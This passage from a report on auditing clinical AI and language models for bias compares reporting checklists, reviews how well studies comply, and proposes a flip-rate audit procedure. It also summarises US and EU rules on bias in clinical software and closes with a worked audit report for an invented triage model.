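Studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarize clinical evidence have their own 12-item checklist, CHART (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*). Researchers should report the chatbot's version (3a), the date and place of each query (6b) and whether each prompt had its own chat session (6c). They should publish every response (6d), which would let a reader recount an audit's flips. They should also report any check for "potentially harmful, biased, or misleading responses" (10c), but they don't have to break the results down by patient group.

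| Checklist | Performance for each patient group | Repeat runs | Model version | Results by specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, with intervals | No | No separate item | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| STANDING Together | Yes, with uncertainty | No | No | No |
| CHART | No | Only if the researchers tested reproducibility | Yes | No |

TRIPOD+AI comes closest to covering specialties, because its items include the study's setting and any differences between sites that the researchers examined. A team that tested a detector only on obstetric notes could still complete any of these checklists. A newer checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), covers language models and other large general-purpose models.

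None of the four is a test of whether a tool is fair enough to use. TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART all state that their checklists are not for appraising a study's quality, and Alderman and colleagues intend their recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist.

### How well researchers comply

Researchers who study fairness often leave out what a reader needs to check their results. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, scored 87 fairness studies on ten reporting items. The average was 4.6, and no study reported all ten. Most (83%) gave the size of each group, but only 44% gave the uncertainty in each group's results and 36% gave the decision threshold and how it was chosen. Without the threshold, a reader can't tell whether a different one would have narrowed the gap between groups. Only 8% reported monitoring fairness over time or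 after deployment.

Other studies often have the data to compare patient groups but don't use it. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found 366 studies of radiology products that recorded patients' sex and could have compared results for men and women, but only 59 (16%) did. The odds that a study analyzed any subgroup rose by about 4% a year, but the interval around that estimate runs from a 4% fall to a 13% rise.

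There is less evidence on language models, but it is similar. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* checked nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports against TRIPOD+AI. One fully reported its approach to fairness, and six didn't mention fairness. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that few addressed fairness or bias. Many also left out details of their prompts, and nobody can repeat an audit without those details.

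Average compliance scores can hide gaps in reporting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, 28 cancer studies met an average of 60% of the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. All 28 got credit for their titles and objectives, but only five (18%) reported how they handled differences in performance between settings or groups of data.

Comparisons between fields can mislead too. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reports average checklist adherence of 28% for machine-learning studies and 38% for conventional ones, but it scored the machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI and the others against the older TRIPOD checklist. Many of the machine-learning studies were probably also published before TRIPOD+AI existed.

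### Four steps for reporting a flip rate

None of the four checklists requires researchers to report a model's instability floor. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* makes the broader complaint that older AI guidelines don't fully account for models that can answer the same question differently each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a procedure for audits that report flip rates:

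1. Run every version of each case several times without changing the wording. Mix the versions in random order and record when each run took place.
2. Report the floor separately for each decision, such as admission or escalation to intensive care.
3. Give each flip rate beside the floors for both versions, and test the direction of the flips with the exact McNemar test. Treat a flip rate within the floor as uninformative.
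4. State the model's settings, and test it with the settings that the deployed system uses.

Running the cases in random order matters because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. If an auditor ran all the cases about white patients on Monday and all the cases about Black patients on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like racial bias.

A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows why a report should include the exact prompts and the floor, which is how often decisions change when the same prompt is repeated. They gave an agent four cases, each requiring six decisions. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions. That might have looked like bias, but repeating the original description word for word changed 5. They also found that they had reworded one of the reference patient's prompts after the model declined to answer,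 which made the comparisons for two of the six decisions invalid. Readers could not have detected this from the flip rates alone.

Measuring the floor for one description took 800 model calls. The researchers point out that safety-net hospitals, which treat many of the patients most at risk of bias, may be least able to pay for such testing.

The paper's rule for choosing the number of cases divides 25 by the floor, which gives the number of pairs expected to produce 25 flips if the description has no effect. At a floor of 8.7%, that is 289 pairs. The paper calls the target of 25 illustrative and notes that it isn't a power calculation. An auditor who used it as one could badly misjudge how many cases are needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 5 percentage points, the standard formula for the McNemar test gives about 625 pairs if the model's answers differ in 20% of pairs,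 and about 250 if they differ in 8%. Dividing 25 by those rates gives 125 and 313, so the rule calls for more cases when fewer are needed.

### What the law requires

Two sets of American rules and one European law address bias in clinical software, but none sets a maximum gap in error rates. By the end of 2025, regulators had proposed weakening or delaying two of the three, so developers and hospitals should check the current text before relying on the dates and duties below.

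#### Discrimination by US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all American hospitals. In a 2024 rule, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

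A language model that reads clinical notes probably falls under this duty, because notes routinely state the patient's age and sex. A tool without such inputs could fall outside the duty but would still be subject to the general ban on discrimination. The rule doesn't require an audit of error rates. HHS said that in judging compliance it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. Developers have no duties under the rule unless they receive federal health funding. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity, which makes the rule less useful against the kind of bias Xue and colleagues measured.

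#### Disclosure by makers of US record software

ONC, the federal office that certifies electronic record software, finalized its HTI-1 rule in early 2024. From January 2025, the rule required developers of certified software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include whether the tool uses attributes such as race or age, how its developer tried to make it fair, and how valid and fair its predictions were in testing. If nobody has tested the tool on outside data, the developer may say that the information isn't available.

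The rule doesn't specify how to measure fairness or what result is acceptable. It also doesn't require hospitals to read the information, or developers of record software to supply it for tools that a hospital buys from another company. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a broader cut in certification rules. If they were removed, hospitals would keep their duties under Section 1557 but would have to get the information through vendor contracts or their own tests.

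#### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes the most detailed duties of the three. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is, or is part of, a medical device that needs outside certification. It also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Software that only drafts notes or flags wording may fall outside both categories.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Their technical documentation must cover accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is meant for, and their instructions must include performance for those groups "when appropriate". Hospitals must follow those instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public hospitals, and private ones providing public services,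 must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use a listed system, such as one for emergency triage.

The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for listed systems and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply to them directly.

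### A worked report for an invented triage model

The report below would fit on about a page. The model, hospital and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | TriageText 3.2, prompt version 7, temperature 0.3, one answer per patient, run from March 2 to 20, 2026. The auditors recorded each recommendation before any nurse saw it. |
| Decision | Escalate for urgent care, or do not escalate. |
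| Reference standard | A patient was urgent if, within 24 hours, he or she died, entered intensive care or received a treatment on a fixed list. |
| Groups | Patients who prefer English (4,800) or Spanish (1,200), with one visit each. The auditors chose this comparison in advance. |
| Floor | The auditors wrote two versions of 600 cases, changing only the preferred language, and ran each version five times in random order. The model disagreed with itself in 6.4% of comparisons for English and 6.8% for Spanish. |
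| Directional test | In the first run, 42 of 600 pairs differed (7.0%). The model escalated only the English version in 27 pairs and only the Spanish version in 15 (exact McNemar test, P = 0.09). The net difference was 2.0 percentage points (interval −0.1 to 4.1). |
| Positive control | The auditors added new confusion to 200 cases that the model had not escalated. It then escalated 192 of them. |

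| Errors (95% interval) | English | Spanish | Spanish minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses among urgent patients | 80/800 = 10% (8% to 12%) | 32/200 = 16% (12% to 22%) | +6 points (1 to 12) |
| False alarms among other patients | 480/4,000 = 12% (11% to 13%) | 110/1,000 = 11% (9% to 13%) | −1 point (−3 to 1) |

| Misses by specialty (95% interval) | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| General emergency | 45/560 = 8% (6% to 11%) | 14/120 = 12% (7% to 19%) |
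| Obstetric triage | 15/120 = 13% (8% to 20%) | 15/60 = 25% (16% to 37%) |
| Psychiatric emergency | 20/120 = 17% (11% to 24%) | 3/20 = 15% (5% to 36%) |

The audit is limited to records from one hospital. If staff failed to treat an urgent patient who then survived without intensive care, the reference standard counts that patient as not urgent, which could hide misses in either group. The psychiatric sample has too few Spanish speakers to support a conclusion. The auditors didn't test other languages or measure how nurses respond to the recommendations. The results may not hold if the model, prompt or settings change.

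In these figures, the model misses urgent Spanish-speaking patients more often, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Part of the gap comes from differences in which departments patients visited, since 30% of the urgent Spanish speakers were in obstetric triage, compared with 15% of the urgent English speakers. If the urgent Spanish speakers had been spread across the three departments in the same proportions as the English speakers, the model would have missed about 14% of them instead of 16%. The directional test doesn't settle whether the stated language itself affects the decision. Notes written through an interpreter might also contain less detail, which swapping the stated language wouldn't detect.

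If the hospital had set a maximum miss rate of 10% for every group, the model would fail for Spanish speakers because their whole interval is above the limit. The interval for English speakers runs from 8% to 12%, so the hospital would need more records to know whether the model met the limit for them.
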